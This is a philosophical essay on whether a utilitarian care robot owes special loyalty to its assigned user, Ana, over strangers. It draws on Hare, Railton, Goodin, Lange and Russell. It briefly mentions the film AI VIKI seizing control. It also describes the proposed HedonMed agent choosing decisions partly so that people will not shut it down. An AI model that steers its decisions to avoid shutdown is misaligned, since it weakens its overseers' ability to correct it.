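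One way to respect the separateness of persons is to compare individual losses and avoid the largest, without adding any together. Ana loses 2.4 if the robot leaves, and each stranger loses 1.0 if it stays. Ana's loss is the largest, so the robot should stay, even if there are thirty strangers.

This result comes entirely from the figures, though it looks like loyalty. If Ana and Bea, the first stranger, swapped figures while Ana remained the assigned person, the largest possible loss would be Bea's, and the rule would require the robot to help Bea and leave Ana without the help she needs. The rule treats people as separate but doesn't account for what somebody owes to Ana in particular. Grau's surviving objection is therefore a good reason to reject the utilitarian sum, but it isn't the objection from special obligations, which needs its own defence.

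### Whether Ana's claim needs a self in the machine

The integrity objection concerns what morality requires the agent to give up, whereas a special obligation is something the agent owes to someone else. A marriage usually involves both, which makes them easy to confuse, but an agent can have a special obligation without any personal attachment. A locum doctor covering a single night shift has no history with the patients on the ward and may feel nothing for them, but she still owes them care that she doesn't owe to patients in the hospital across town.

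Grau describes another scene from *I, Robot* that shows the same thing. Near the end of the film, a robot called Sonny is about to help Spooner stop VIKI, the central computer that has seized control to protect humanity from itself. Spooner orders Sonny to save Susan Calvin instead. Spooner is the one attached to her, and his attachment would be just as real if Sonny had no inner life.

Even if a machine is only a tool and, unlike the locum, cannot have duties, people can breach their own duties by using it. For example, a hospital might install a ventilator that disconnects itself from a patient whenever someone in the corridor would gain more from it. The hospital has duties to the patient even though the ventilator has none. In a severe shortage, the hospital might be justified in moving the ventilator, but it would still have to answer to the patient or the family for doing so.

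Writers on AI systems have proposed several sources for such a claim. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) considers artificial search-and-rescue agents whose user names a victim to rescue. Naming the victim creates an explicit obligation, from which the agent should normally derive a commitment. This doesn't require the agent to have a self, but it leaves open who holds the claim. The victim may not know she has been named, and then the duty looks more like one owed to the user.

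Roles are another possible source of special obligations. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and changes the subject. This would seem badly wrong from a mental health screener but might seem a sensible limit from a maths tutor. The two chatbots could be running the same model, so the difference can't come from their inner lives. The example shows what people would find appropriate, but it doesn't establish what anyone owes the user.

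Reliance is a better foundation for special obligations. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes a financial adviser who wins a client's trust through months of attentive, personal advice. The adviser can't dismiss the client's reliance on the grounds that he never formally promised anything. Suppose the adviser's firm scripted everything he said and did for the client. The firm has obligations to the client because it designed the service to produce reliance, knew that it would, and profits from it. Those obligations hold whether or not the adviser has any of his own, so they would remain if a machine replaced him.

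One of the real cases Lange has in mind is the companion app Replika. In February 2023 the company that makes it, Luka, removed sexually explicit roleplay, and people who had talked to their companions for months or years found them "cold" or "a different person". Lange calls the underlying problem *normative hollowing*, meaning that the interaction draws out commitment but no agent inside it bears the obligations that would normally follow. Those obligations fall on the company, which is outside the interaction, but they don't require it to keep the relationship going for ever. Lange doesn't extend the argument to products that never invite a personal bond, so how far it applies to Ana depends on how the company designed the robot to behave towards her.

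Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, comes closer to Ana's case. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. This duty arises when one party undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on this. Discretion alone doesn't create it, since employers have discretion too. Lange argues that a developer can make such an undertaking through a product's design, and then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer can breach these duties even if no user is harmed. A utilitarian has to deny this, but it would explain why a promise to Ana still counts after she forgets it.

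The account covers one user and one developer at a time. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, and this is where a utilitarian would challenge the account most strongly. If the three strangers have never dealt with the company, it owes loyalty only to Ana. If they are customers whose own robots have broken down, the company owes loyalty to all four, and that duty by itself doesn't settle where the one working robot should go.

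### Moral saints and machines without favourites

Gips saw the lack of a personal life as an opportunity. A strict utilitarian about to eat in a restaurant has to ask whether the money would be better spent on starving children, and one about to see a film should stay home and pay for vaccinations. Gips wrote that few people could live like this all the time, "but a robot could". He imagined a government or a wealthy philanthropist building thousands of ethical robots and releasing them to help people, though he wondered whether we would like the consequences. Grau agrees that sainthood should be easier for robots, provided nobody builds them with a self they have to suppress.

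Whether these robots would breach special obligations depends on how people come to have them. If the philanthropist simply releases them, nobody has a claim to any particular robot, and sending each one where it will do the most good seems as reasonable as it does for ambulances. The objection begins to apply when someone assigns one of them to Ana and she arranges her life around it, even though the program may be exactly the same. So Gips's proposal is most plausible for machines that provide a public service, and much less plausible for a carer that a family has bought.

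Some people go further and count having no favourites as a merit in any machine. JEREMY's designers listed strict impartiality among its possible advantages over a human. They have a point, because much human partiality is nepotism or prejudice, and a machine that allocates council housing has no relatives to favour. The people a machine affects may also care far more about what it does to them than about what it feels.

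A good nurse may have no favourites among her eight patients and still owe them more than she owes the patients on another ward. A machine can also be partial without having friends. Lange points out that a commercial assistant may face a conflict of loyalty if its developer tunes it to keep users engaged. Removing family ties from a decision does little to make it impartial if the company's interests take their place.

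### Whether machines can fulfil such obligations at all

Symons and Sanwoolu argue in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* that AI cannot fulfil the agent-relative obligations of close relationships. They give the example of a parent whose child has left her lunch at home. The parent may take it to her, even if other children at the school are equally hungry. If the parent shared it equally among all of them, the child would probably feel neglected, and Symons and Sanwoolu think she would be right to expect some favour. They hold that without that expectation, the relationship would no longer be one between parent and child.

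Symons and Sanwoolu's argument from finitude starts from the film *Her*, in which a lonely writer, Theodore, falls in love with an AI operating system called Samantha and then learns that it is talking to thousands of other people at once. A person who loves someone gives them time and attention that could have gone elsewhere, but Samantha gives up nothing. Designers could limit the number of relationships a system can have, or give it a finite lifespan, but Symons and Sanwoolu think these limits would not be enough. Even if the argument works for Samantha, it has less force against Ana's robot, which has only one body and can't be with anyone elsewhere while it is with Ana.

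They also imagine Parentbot, a system that parents a huge number of children, with each copy favouring its own child. Suppose two of these children compete for one college place. The copies will work against each other, and if the system evens out the results, neither child is special to it any more. This is a real difficulty if the copies are a single agent. If each copy is a separate agent, they are much like two mothers whose daughters have applied for the same place, and nobody thinks those mothers' duties are impossible to fulfil.

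The second argument is about how machine learning works. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a single number, called the loss. When engineers have two conflicting aims, such as more lift and less drag in an aircraft wing, they have to decide how much each matters relative to the other before a system can pick a best design. Symons and Sanwoolu conclude that AI must put agent-relative and agent-neutral considerations on one scale. They think people don't have to do this. For example, someone who has promised to feed a friend's cat twice a day can decide whether to skip one feeding to see a favourite comedian without converting the promise and the show into the same units.

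This argument has two weaknesses. Training uses the loss to adjust a model, but it doesn't follow that the finished system scores its options on a single scale. A single scale can also favour one person to any degree. Suppose we multiply Ana's entry in JEREMY's table by 100 and leave the three strangers' entries unchanged. Any two different entries for Ana were at least 0.1 apart, so they are now at least 10 apart. The strangers' combined total can only range from −4.8 to 4.8, a spread of 9.6, so it can never outweigh a difference to Ana. The program still maximises one number, but it always puts Ana first and uses the strangers' entries only to break ties.

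Symons and Sanwoolu may still be right that a machine can't be anyone's parent or friend. That would be a reason for people to keep those roles. It would not release the company that provides Ana's robot from a commitment to look after her, because keeping that commitment doesn't require the robot to love her.

### Whether machines and humans have the same duties

*Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* rejects the equivalence thesis, the claim that the same moral reasons apply to a human and a robot in the same situation. Ho's main case is Tom, who is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to die. In one version a passer-by called Rachel stops him, and in the other a robot does. Ho thinks the robot's interference is worse, even if both are justified, because the robot has no good or ill will for Tom to respond to. Rachel acts out of care, so Tom can meaningfully resent her and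 perhaps forgive her later.

Ho draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who thought that attitudes like resentment and gratitude belong to the relationships people have simply because they live among one another. These relationships give every human a reason to show concern for every other human. Ho calls this a "human-relative reason", and robots without feelings or personhood lack it.

This does little to help the utilitarian, because the missing reason holds between any two people and so isn't a special obligation. Ho says that robots as well as humans can have ordinary agent-relative reasons, which come from particular relationships. The equivalence thesis also implies that a robot in a carer's position has a carer's reasons. So both sides of this dispute can accept that Ana's robot has a special reason to help her.

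It is less clear which relationships can supply such a reason. Ho also thinks that robots don't have genuine interpersonal relationships with humans. He adds that a disloyal husband who no longer loves his wife may have a weaker reason to intervene for her good than a loyal friend. If some duties depend on affection, a machine without feelings can't take them over. Ho imagines a father who buys the best available care robot to bring up his daughter. She may reasonably feel that he doesn't love her enough, however well the robot behaves. Ana can send her robot to fetch her son from school, but she can't hand over all her duties as his mother.

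### Which complaints survive

Grau's argument weakens the complaint about reasons most. A robot with no motives of its own can't have the wrong ones, and if it reliably stays when it should, Ana may not mind what it calculates. The complaint still applies to advisers, because a person may act on the reasons a machine supplies. It also takes a new form if a company builds a robot to seem devoted when its program would make it leave for a net gain of 0.6, because Ana could then object to the company's pretence.

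The complaint about verdicts applies if somebody owes Ana the robot's help, but not otherwise. If the robot belongs to the town and just happened to be on her street that morning, she has no special claim to its help, and it may well be right for the robot to leave her and help the three strangers.

The complaint about the past hardly depends on the machine. If the robot told Ana last night that it would stay, it may not have made a promise, since it's doubtful that a thing without a will can make one. But a company that builds robots to say such things is responsible for the reliance they create. One of Lange's recommended design principles is that providers should not let a system generate commitments they are unwilling to sustain, such as "I'll always be here for you." A company that sells a strictly utilitarian carer would have to make it say that it will stay unless it can do more good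 elsewhere.

Ana can also still complain that someone has wronged her, but she has to take the complaint to the company or the relative who arranged her care. The robot can produce an apology, but as Lange says of companions whose provider has changed them, no agent inside the interaction can answer for what happened.

Ana can also give up her claim, and the robot's lack of a self doesn't affect that either. Suppose only one stranger needs help, and Ana tells the robot to go and wouldn't be at all distressed if it did. Leaving scores 1.0 and staying scores 1.6, so JEREMY keeps the robot at her side. In Ho's account of the film, Spooner repeatedly told the robot to save the girl, and it saved him anyway.

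## Favouring some people as a means to everyone's welfare

A utilitarian can agree that somebody owes Ana the robot's help and still hold that everyone's welfare counts equally. The usual reply to the objection is that people do the most good when each looks after particular others, so an impartial theory will support a good deal of partiality. Chappell and Meissner say that utilitarians can endorse special obligations as a practice while giving them no basic role in the theory. They argue that most people would do less good over a lifetime without friends and family to keep them healthy and motivated, and that young children need adults who care for them in particular if they are to grow up well.

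The point about motivation doesn't apply to Ana's robot, which can't burn out, but the point about children may, because it depends on what the person receiving care needs. Philosophers devised the main versions of this reply with human limits in mind, so each version needs checking before anyone applies it to a machine.

### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, starts from a small dilemma. He has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river, but a lifelong friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. He may decide that he ought to show his friend round, and still feel that he ought not to break his promise. Ross had noticed the same compunction. Hare attributes it to a good upbringing, and thinks that a man who could break the promise without feeling it would be a morally worse person.

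Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "keep your promises", which they have learned so thoroughly that breaking them feels wrong. At the critical level, they set these intuitions aside and look for a judgment about the exact situation that they could accept whichever person's position they occupied. He argued that this judgment must be the one that is best overall for everyone involved, so it will be the one an act utilitarian would make.

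A being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare called the archangel, would need only critical thinking. The rest of us also need principles, because we are often short of time, can't learn rules of unlimited complexity, and "cook" our calculations in our own favour. Someone who wants to lie his way out of trouble, for example, can easily persuade himself that the lie will do him a lot of good and little harm to anyone else.

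On Hare's account, critical thinking also selects the principles. The best set is the one whose acceptance leads people to act most nearly as the archangel would. He compared this to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one every time, and describing a driver trapped in a burning car is no argument against the rule. He thought critics of utilitarianism made a related mistake when they tested it on bizarre cases, which our intuitions aren't suited to.

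Ana's robot is closer to the archangel than we are in some respects. It calculates quickly, doesn't get tired and has no interests of its own to protect, so Hare's reasons for firm rules weaken as machines improve. They still have some force, because faster calculation doesn't by itself improve the estimates that go into the sum. The company that builds the robot can also bias the figures, for example by scoring outcomes in a way that keeps its costs down. Hare thought that how often we should think like an archangel depends on how far we can trust our own powers, and so is not a philosophical question. The same seems true for a machine, which means that a rule like "stay with the assigned person" could stop being justified if machines become trustworthy enough.

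### HedonMed

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) propose HedonMed, a medical agent with Hare's two levels built in. They present it as an eventual successor to EthEl, a robot carer that Michael and Susan Anderson based on Ross's duties. They thought the technology for HedonMed did not yet exist.

HedonMed would be a *satisficing* utilitarian, meaning that it would identify every act that is good enough and carry out any one of them, whether or not it was the best. If it foresaw that it would not finish calculating in time, or if it lacked information, it would follow simple rules such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". It would keep calculating in the meantime and replace the rule with the result once it finished.

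This differs from Hare's view more than it appears to. Lucas and Comstock call the fallback rules "rules of thumb", a term that Hare rejected as thoroughly misleading. An engineer feels no compunction about departing from a rule of thumb, but someone who breaks a promise should. Lucas and Comstock also quote the philosopher Gary Varner, who says that people who have properly internalised such rules will hesitate to break them even when clear critical thinking favours doing so. HedonMed would not hesitate. If its rule were "stay with the patient", Ana could rely on it to follow that rule only until it finished its calculation, and a faster processor would shorten that time.

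There is also a tension in what Lucas and Comstock want patients to believe. They expect patients to distrust machines at first, and say the agents must earn trust by making decisions that "always place first the welfare of the agents' individual patients". But they later say that HedonMed's theory weighs each person's utility equally. In their example, Paul has a small, tolerable pain, and Peter, who is nearby, will die without the medication that would relieve Paul's pain. A doctor who follows the theory will not hesitate to put Peter's need first.

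Few people would object to that. But if Paul is the doctor's patient and Peter isn't, the doctor has not put Paul's welfare first, and anyone who told Paul that it would always come first misled him. The problem is worse when the stakes are closer, as they are for Ana and the strangers.

Lucas and Comstock can partly answer this objection, because HedonMed would take people's reactions into account. If it knew that everyone associated with it would find a decision so inhumane that they would shut it down, it would have a decisive reason not to make that decision. It might therefore put patients first whenever doing otherwise would lose their trust. This assurance is weaker than the one patients started with, since it covers only decisions they would notice and mind.

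Satisficing might seem to help Ana more. Lucas and Comstock count a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappier. Ana loses 0.8 if the robot leaves, so leaving fails this test. Staying passes because it helps Ana and leaves the strangers no worse off than before. By this definition, the robot should stay even if there are thirty strangers.

But the definition protects anyone whom an act would make unhappy, whether or not the robot is assigned to them. If Ana didn't mind the robot leaving, both acts would be adequate and HedonMed could do either, even though she would go without the help she needs if it left. Lucas and Comstock also say that agents should always prefer the act with the best expected consequences for everyone, and conclude that such a machine's only duty is "to produce the greatest good". A programmer who followed those passages would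 send the robot to the strangers.

### Knowing how to help

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends partiality on the grounds that we can predict the effects of our acts much better for a small, familiar group than for strangers. If living ethically means choosing acts that are likely to turn out well, someone who concentrates on friends and family may be doing what an impartial theory recommends.

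Ana's table already contains a reason of this kind. The robot is very likely to benefit her (0.8) and only somewhat likely to benefit each stranger (0.5). Suppose the whole difference arises because the robot knows less about the strangers. If it knew them as well as it knows Ana, each of them would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and leaving to help two of them would score 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, which beats staying. With its present knowledge, leaving beats staying only if the robot can help at least three strangers.

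Jackson's argument also gets weaker as machines improve. No doctor can know ten thousand people as well as her own family, but a robot with access to a whole town's medical records might come fairly close. Privacy rules could keep those records from it, and after two years in Ana's house it would still know things about her that no record contains. Even then, it would have reason to favour Ana only as long as it knew her better than it knew other people.

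In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009), the philosopher Michael Smith describes a case with no such gap. A man called Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise identical, but he gives the money to his child. Jackson's argument can't justify this choice, because Bloggs is not relying on any better knowledge of what would help his child.

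Smith thinks the objection is best understood as a worry about what would happen if many people tried to maximise impartial value. They would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would probably be worse off. Robots that have no projects could all maximise impartial value without that loss. The people they look after might still lose something, but that loss concerns what clients can count on and has little to do with how much a robot knows about strangers.

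### Goodin's lifeguard

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, treats special duties as general duties that a community has shared out among its members. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. If they all rush in, they will get in each other's way, and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special responsibility to attempt the rescue. People may choose her because she swims well, but her responsibility comes from the appointment. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients.

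This account fits a robot carer better than a parent or a friend, because someone actually assigned the robot to Ana. It also explains why the robot should usually leave strangers to others. Goodin thinks people may favour those in their charge because they can presume that everybody has a protector. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient without a doctor, all the doctors there become responsible for that patient.

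Whether the robot should stay with Ana therefore depends partly on who else can help the three strangers. If an ambulance is on its way, the robot should stay, but if nobody else is coming, it is partly responsible for the strangers too. Goodin holds that special duties get all their moral force from general duties, and that general duties can override special ones at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. A net gain of 0.6 hardly seems exceptional, though thirty people in danger would.

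Goodin also separates doing a job from deciding who should have it. Other people on the beach should let the lifeguard carry out the rescue unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent, and any decision to replace her should be made in another forum. This suggests that a dispatcher might be entitled to reassign Ana's robot to the strangers even though the robot shouldn't reassign itself.

Some of Goodin's reasons for fixed assignments depend on human limits. People can't absorb information about many cases at once, and helpers who don't coordinate get in each other's way. Robots in constant contact could divide up the work afresh every minute, so a town with such robots might have little need to give anyone a robot of their own. Ana would then be like someone waiting for an ambulance. But Goodin also mentions processes that work only if each person has a particular champion, such as a child's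 development or a trial with opposing lawyers. If caring for someone with a failing memory is such a process, better coordination won't replace a familiar carer.

### Railton's devoted husband

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living the life that does the most good but doesn't assume that this requires calculating before every choice. His example is Juan, who explains his devotion to his wife, Linda, by saying that he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who had the most need.

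Juan doesn't usually act for the sake of the general good. But he would seek a different sort of life if he didn't think his own was morally defensible, so he meets what Railton calls a *counterfactual condition*.

Railton then considers a case where love and the general good conflict. Juan and Linda live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows he would do more good by staying at home and sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt.

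Railton says that Juan acts wrongly, but it may be right for him to have the character that leads him to do so. To be someone who would stay at home and write the cheque, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. Chappell and Meissner note that Parfit calls wrong acts that come from good motives, like Juan's, "blameless wrongdoing".

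The argument relies on the choice of characters being limited. Juan can't make himself devoted to Linda except in weeks when a well would do more good. A robot's builder may be able to write the rule "stay with Ana unless leaving would gain more than 0.5". If builders can write exceptions that precisely, Railton's reason for leaving them out no longer applies. Machines that get their behaviour from training may be more like Juan, because changing one tendency can disturb others.

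The counterfactual condition could apply to the company instead of the robot. The robot would simply stay with Ana, and the company would review its records every year and change the rule if it was doing harm. Railton argues that a commitment can be conditional and still be real, and he points out that affection rarely changes overnight. Because software can change overnight, Ana might wake up to a robot with different priorities, much as Replika's users did in 2023.

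### Williams's complaint again

Railton distinguishes between how Juan decides (the decision procedure) and what makes his acts right (the criterion). Grau denies that this distinction is enough to answer the "one thought too many" objection, but he calls Railton's article an "extremely sophisticated and insightful response" to worries of this kind, and it is probably the best answer utilitarians have.

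Railton concedes part of the complaint. He contrasts Juan with John, who says he looks after his wife, Anne, because people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, as he is with her. Anne might reasonably feel hurt. But Railton also describes Helen, who supports a depressed friend and then explains that the friend deserved it and that they had promised to stick together. Her explanation sounds cold too, even though she appeals to duties and reciprocity rather than total welfare, so the problem is not unique to utilitarians.

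Unlike Anne, Linda has a husband, Juan, who is moved directly by the thought of her. Railton argues that a reason can be direct without always overriding other reasons. A man can be committed to his wife and to his child, each for their own sake, even though at most one of those commitments can prevail when they conflict. Juan turns to the impartial justification only when he asks whether the way he lives is defensible, and a wife might well prefer a husband who is willing to ask that question.

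Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the problem is the conditions that govern the relationship, whatever the agent's motives within it. Railton had already answered that a critic must show that these particular conditions would spoil the marriage. Whether they would seems to depend on how easily they would lead the husband to end it. A husband who would leave only if the marriage became morally indefensible is still devoted, but this is much less obvious if he would leave for a net gain of 0.6. The same applies to a carer.

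A different answer, which *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy, is that utilitarian motives can already include direct concern for individuals. Someone may want total welfare to be high because he cares about Ana for her own sake and about Bea for hers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks utilitarians care only about the total, but it gives him no reason to favour Ana over Bea.

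Railton's answer is most useful for a machine that gives advice. Such a machine could tell the man at the water's edge to save his wife because she is his wife. Its builders could have utilitarian reasons for making it say this, but Williams's complaint about their theory would still apply.

### What Ana's trust is worth

In the original table, which includes only the immediate effects on four people, leaving beats staying by 2.2 to 1.6. Suppose that leaving also damages trust, so that Ana is slower to ask the robot for help afterwards, or other owners hear what happened and become wary of their own robots. If T is the total welfare lost this way, leaving scores 2.2 − T, so staying is right whenever T is greater than 0.6.

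That isn't a large amount. On JEREMY's scale, one person who is very likely to end up somewhat worse off adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 to T, which is enough. Four other owners who are each "not very likely" to end up somewhat worse off add 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is also enough. Three would produce a tie. Chappell and Meissner argue more generally that acting in ways people widely regard as wrong is socially risky, and that the risk of a backlash can reverse the long-run value of an impartial act.

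For *n* strangers, staying is right only if T is greater than *n* − 2.4, so the threshold rises from 1.6 for four strangers to 27.6 for thirty. This is roughly the pattern a critic would want, since the robot stays when the gain from leaving is small and leaves when it is large.

T is hard to estimate. It has to be a net figure, because people may also lose trust in robots that ignore strangers in an emergency. Surveys can show what people say they expect, but not how much welfare depends on it. Utilitarians will be tempted to choose the value that fits their intuition, 0.7 if they feel that the robot ought to stay and 0.5 if they feel that it ought to go. Hare warned about people who manipulate their calculations to suit themselves, and philosophers can do this too.

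T also depends on somebody finding out that the robot left. Suppose Ana is asleep and would still benefit just as much from the robot's help, but nobody, including her, will ever learn that it left. T and her distress are then both zero. Leaving scores 3.0 and staying 1.6, so the robot should go. A critic will say that Ana had a claim to its help whether she was awake or not. The appeal to trust can explain why robots should be seen to be loyal to their clients, but it gives the robot no reason to stay with Ana when nobody will find out.

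### One rule in many machines

The calculation changes if a company is choosing a program for all its robots, rather than one robot choosing what to do this morning. Suppose the company has 10,000 robots, each in a different home, and one in a hundred faces an emergency like Ana's each year. Setting trust aside, a program that tells robots to leave in these emergencies gains 100 × 0.6 = 60 a year compared with one that tells them to stay. But if clients know how the program works, all 10,000 may feel less secure, including the 9,900 whose robots have no reason to leave that year. "Always stay" is the better program if clients lose more than 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.006 each on average.

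Robots that calculate the effects of one act at a time could miss most of this loss. By the time Ana's robot is deciding whether to leave, clients already know what kind of program it runs, and one more departure may hardly affect their confidence. So each of the hundred robots could correctly calculate that leaving does more good, even though the company would have done more good by installing a program that never lets them leave.

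The case for judging rules by their general effects is stronger for machines than for people. Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Railton rejects this view because the rules may not be generally accepted, and following them when others don't could be disastrous. A company that puts the same program in every robot largely removes that worry, at least among its own robots. An act utilitarian can accept this case without changing theories, because installing the program is itself an act, and the company can judge it by the total welfare it produces.

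Copying a bad rule also multiplies its effects. If thirty strangers need help, a robot that always stays forgoes 27.6, as much as it would forgo in 46 emergencies like Ana's. The company would probably do better with an exception for disasters. Hare thought people's principles had to be simple enough to learn, but a program can hold far more exceptions than a person can remember. However, clients also need to be able to predict what their robots will do, and they can't take much comfort from a rule they don't understand.

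The best rule still depends on the estimate. If the company found that its clients lost only 0.005 each from knowing that their robots might leave, it ought to update the robots, and the next time three strangers needed help, Ana's robot would leave to help them.

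## Giving some people's welfare extra weight

If Ana's robot should stay with her even when leaving would produce more total welfare, a designer can keep JEREMY's addition and give up equal weights. Let u(j) be the entry for person j in the table, which already allows for likelihood, and let w(i, j) be the weight that agent i gives to that person's welfare. Agent i then chooses the act that maximises

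w(i, 1)·u(1) + w(i, 2)·u(2) + … + w(i, n)·u(n)

JEREMY is the special case in which every weight is 1. In the new formula, i identifies the robot that is choosing, which JEREMY's input screen had no field for. Ana's robot can therefore give her a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, while a neighbor's robot does the same for the neighbor.

The mathematics of adding up welfare allows unequal weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, on fairly weak assumptions, an agent acting for a group must maximise some weighted sum of its members' utilities. To get equal weights, he needed the further argument that an "impersonal" agent should use them, as Russell (2019) explains in *Human Compatible*. Someone who thinks Ana's robot isn't impersonal can accept the theorem and reject the equal weights.

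### Whether the result is still utilitarian

In 1982 the economist Amartya Sen explored the idea that a moral theory could judge acts by their outcomes and still rank those outcomes differently for different people. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, gives the example of a theory on which Jones should give extra weight to his own children's welfare and Smith to his own children's. Sen compared value with beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east, and both statements can be objectively true.

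Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, proposes ranking outcomes by whatever makes acts right or wrong under a rival theory. If the rival theory forbids you to neglect your own patient, then outcomes in which you neglect your patient rank low for you. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, the philosopher Jamie Dreier concludes that two theories that necessarily agree about which acts are right are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

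Many philosophers would deny that the weighted sum is utilitarian. Classic utilitarianism holds that equal benefits to different people matter equally and that outcomes rank the same from every standpoint, and the weighted sum drops both claims. Even egoism fits the formula, with a weight of 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else.

Regan went further and argued that relative rankings defeat the purpose of judging acts by their consequences, which is to explain why acts are right. Suppose Jones says he helped his son because doing so had good consequences. They were good from Jones's point of view but bad from Smith's, so Jones must also explain why he acted on his own point of view. If he answers that the theory requires it, the goodness of the consequences hasn't fully explained why the act was right. Regan also thought the comparison with Everest failed. Different light reaches the eye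 from each side of the mountain, but if Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are judging the same broken leg. He admitted that his argument was weaker against the reading Sen probably intended than against two others.

The philosopher Mark Schroeder has questioned whether "good relative to me" is a coherent idea, since it means neither good for me nor good overall. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Commonsense Consequentialism*, a review of Portmore's later book, Portmore tries to do without the idea by asking which outcome the agent has most reason to prefer. Dreier finds it plausible that I should prefer my children's safety to your children's, and that you should prefer the reverse. This approach works better for parents than for household robots, because it is hard to say what a robot ought to want. The company that promised Ana a carer may have reason to prefer that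 its robot stays with her, and that reason would have to justify giving her welfare extra weight.

What philosophers call the design matters to the argument about special obligations. A utilitarian who makes the weights a basic part of the theory has accepted the objection's first premise, that the robot sometimes ought to help Ana even though another act would produce more total welfare. A builder may not care about the label, and the philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites his own duty-based theory as a ranking of outcomes only so that he can apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty.

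### How much weight Ana needs

With a weight of w on Ana and 1 on each of the three strangers, staying scores 1.6w and leaving scores 3.0 − 0.8w. The two acts tie at 2.0 when w is 1.25, and the robot helps Ana when w is higher. A weight of 1.25 is a fairly mild preference. With n strangers, w must exceed n ÷ 2.4 for the robot to help Ana.

| Number of strangers | Weight Ana needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
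| 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 4.17 |
| 30 | 12.5 |

Whatever weight the designer gives Ana's welfare, the welfare of enough strangers will outweigh it. With a weight of 10, for example, the robot stays if there are 23 strangers and leaves if there are 25.

A moderate fixed weight may give the right result, because common sense doesn't treat special obligations as absolute. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that he ought not to save his child from a cut or bruise if he could save a stranger's life instead, but that he ought to save his child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater harm. Giving his child's welfare a moderate fixed extra weight yields both judgments.

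Extra weight works less well when many people each have very little at stake. With a weight of 10, the 2.4 that Ana stands to lose counts as 24, but 121 strangers who each stand to gain 0.2, JEREMY's smallest benefit, add up to 24.2. The robot would therefore leave Ana without help she badly needs in order to give 121 people a small chance of a slightly more pleasant morning. A larger weight would only raise the number of strangers needed to outweigh Ana. Changing the weights can't solve the problem, because it comes from adding up small benefits.

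Extra weight on Ana's welfare applies to everything that affects it. A nurse has a duty to care for her patient, but she needn't count the patient's enjoyment of a television programme ten times as much as a visitor's. The designer could restrict the weight to needs that fall within the robot's job, but somebody would have to decide which needs those are.

### Who sets the weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that lets people give their own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's, and notes that the choice of ten seems arbitrary. Judgments about cases can narrow the range. A designer who thinks the robot should stay when there are three strangers and leave when there are thirty needs a weight between 1.25 and 12.5. But a weight chosen this way only summarises verdicts the designer already held, so it can't be evidence for them.

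Russell thinks a robot would need some loyalty to its owner, because nobody would buy one that was likely to abandon its owner for needier people abroad. He suggests that the extra weight it gives the owner's welfare might depend on how much the owner paid. Society might have to compensate the owner if it wanted the robot to help other people too. This could be a sensible way to share out a machine's services, but it doesn't fit special obligations very well, because a promise to a poor client binds as much as a promise to a rich one.

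People's concern for each other could produce unequal weights without anyone having to set them. Russell models this concern with "caring factors". Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a factor C_AB times Bob's, and Bob's utility is his own well-being plus C_BA times Alice's. If a robot simply adds the two utilities, the total is

(1 + C_BA) × Alice's well-being + (1 + C_AB) × Bob's well-being

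The more other people care about someone, the more that person's well-being counts. Suppose Ana's son cares about her well-being a quarter as much as his own, and nobody cares about the strangers. If the robot includes the son's utility in its sum, Ana's weight is 1.25 and each stranger's is 1. But the strangers presumably have families too, which would raise their weights. A patient with no family would get the lowest weight, although she may depend on her carer more than anyone. Ana would also have the same weight for every robot, so her own robot would have no more reason to favour her than any other robot would.

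Another difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Russell explains that if they don't, each person's weight has to change over time, depending on how well their beliefs fit what happens. If the robot acts for several people and Ana's memory is failing, she might count for a little less each time her expectations are wrong. The designer can prevent this by using the robot's own forecasts for everyone, but the robot will then pass over some plans that all of them would have preferred.

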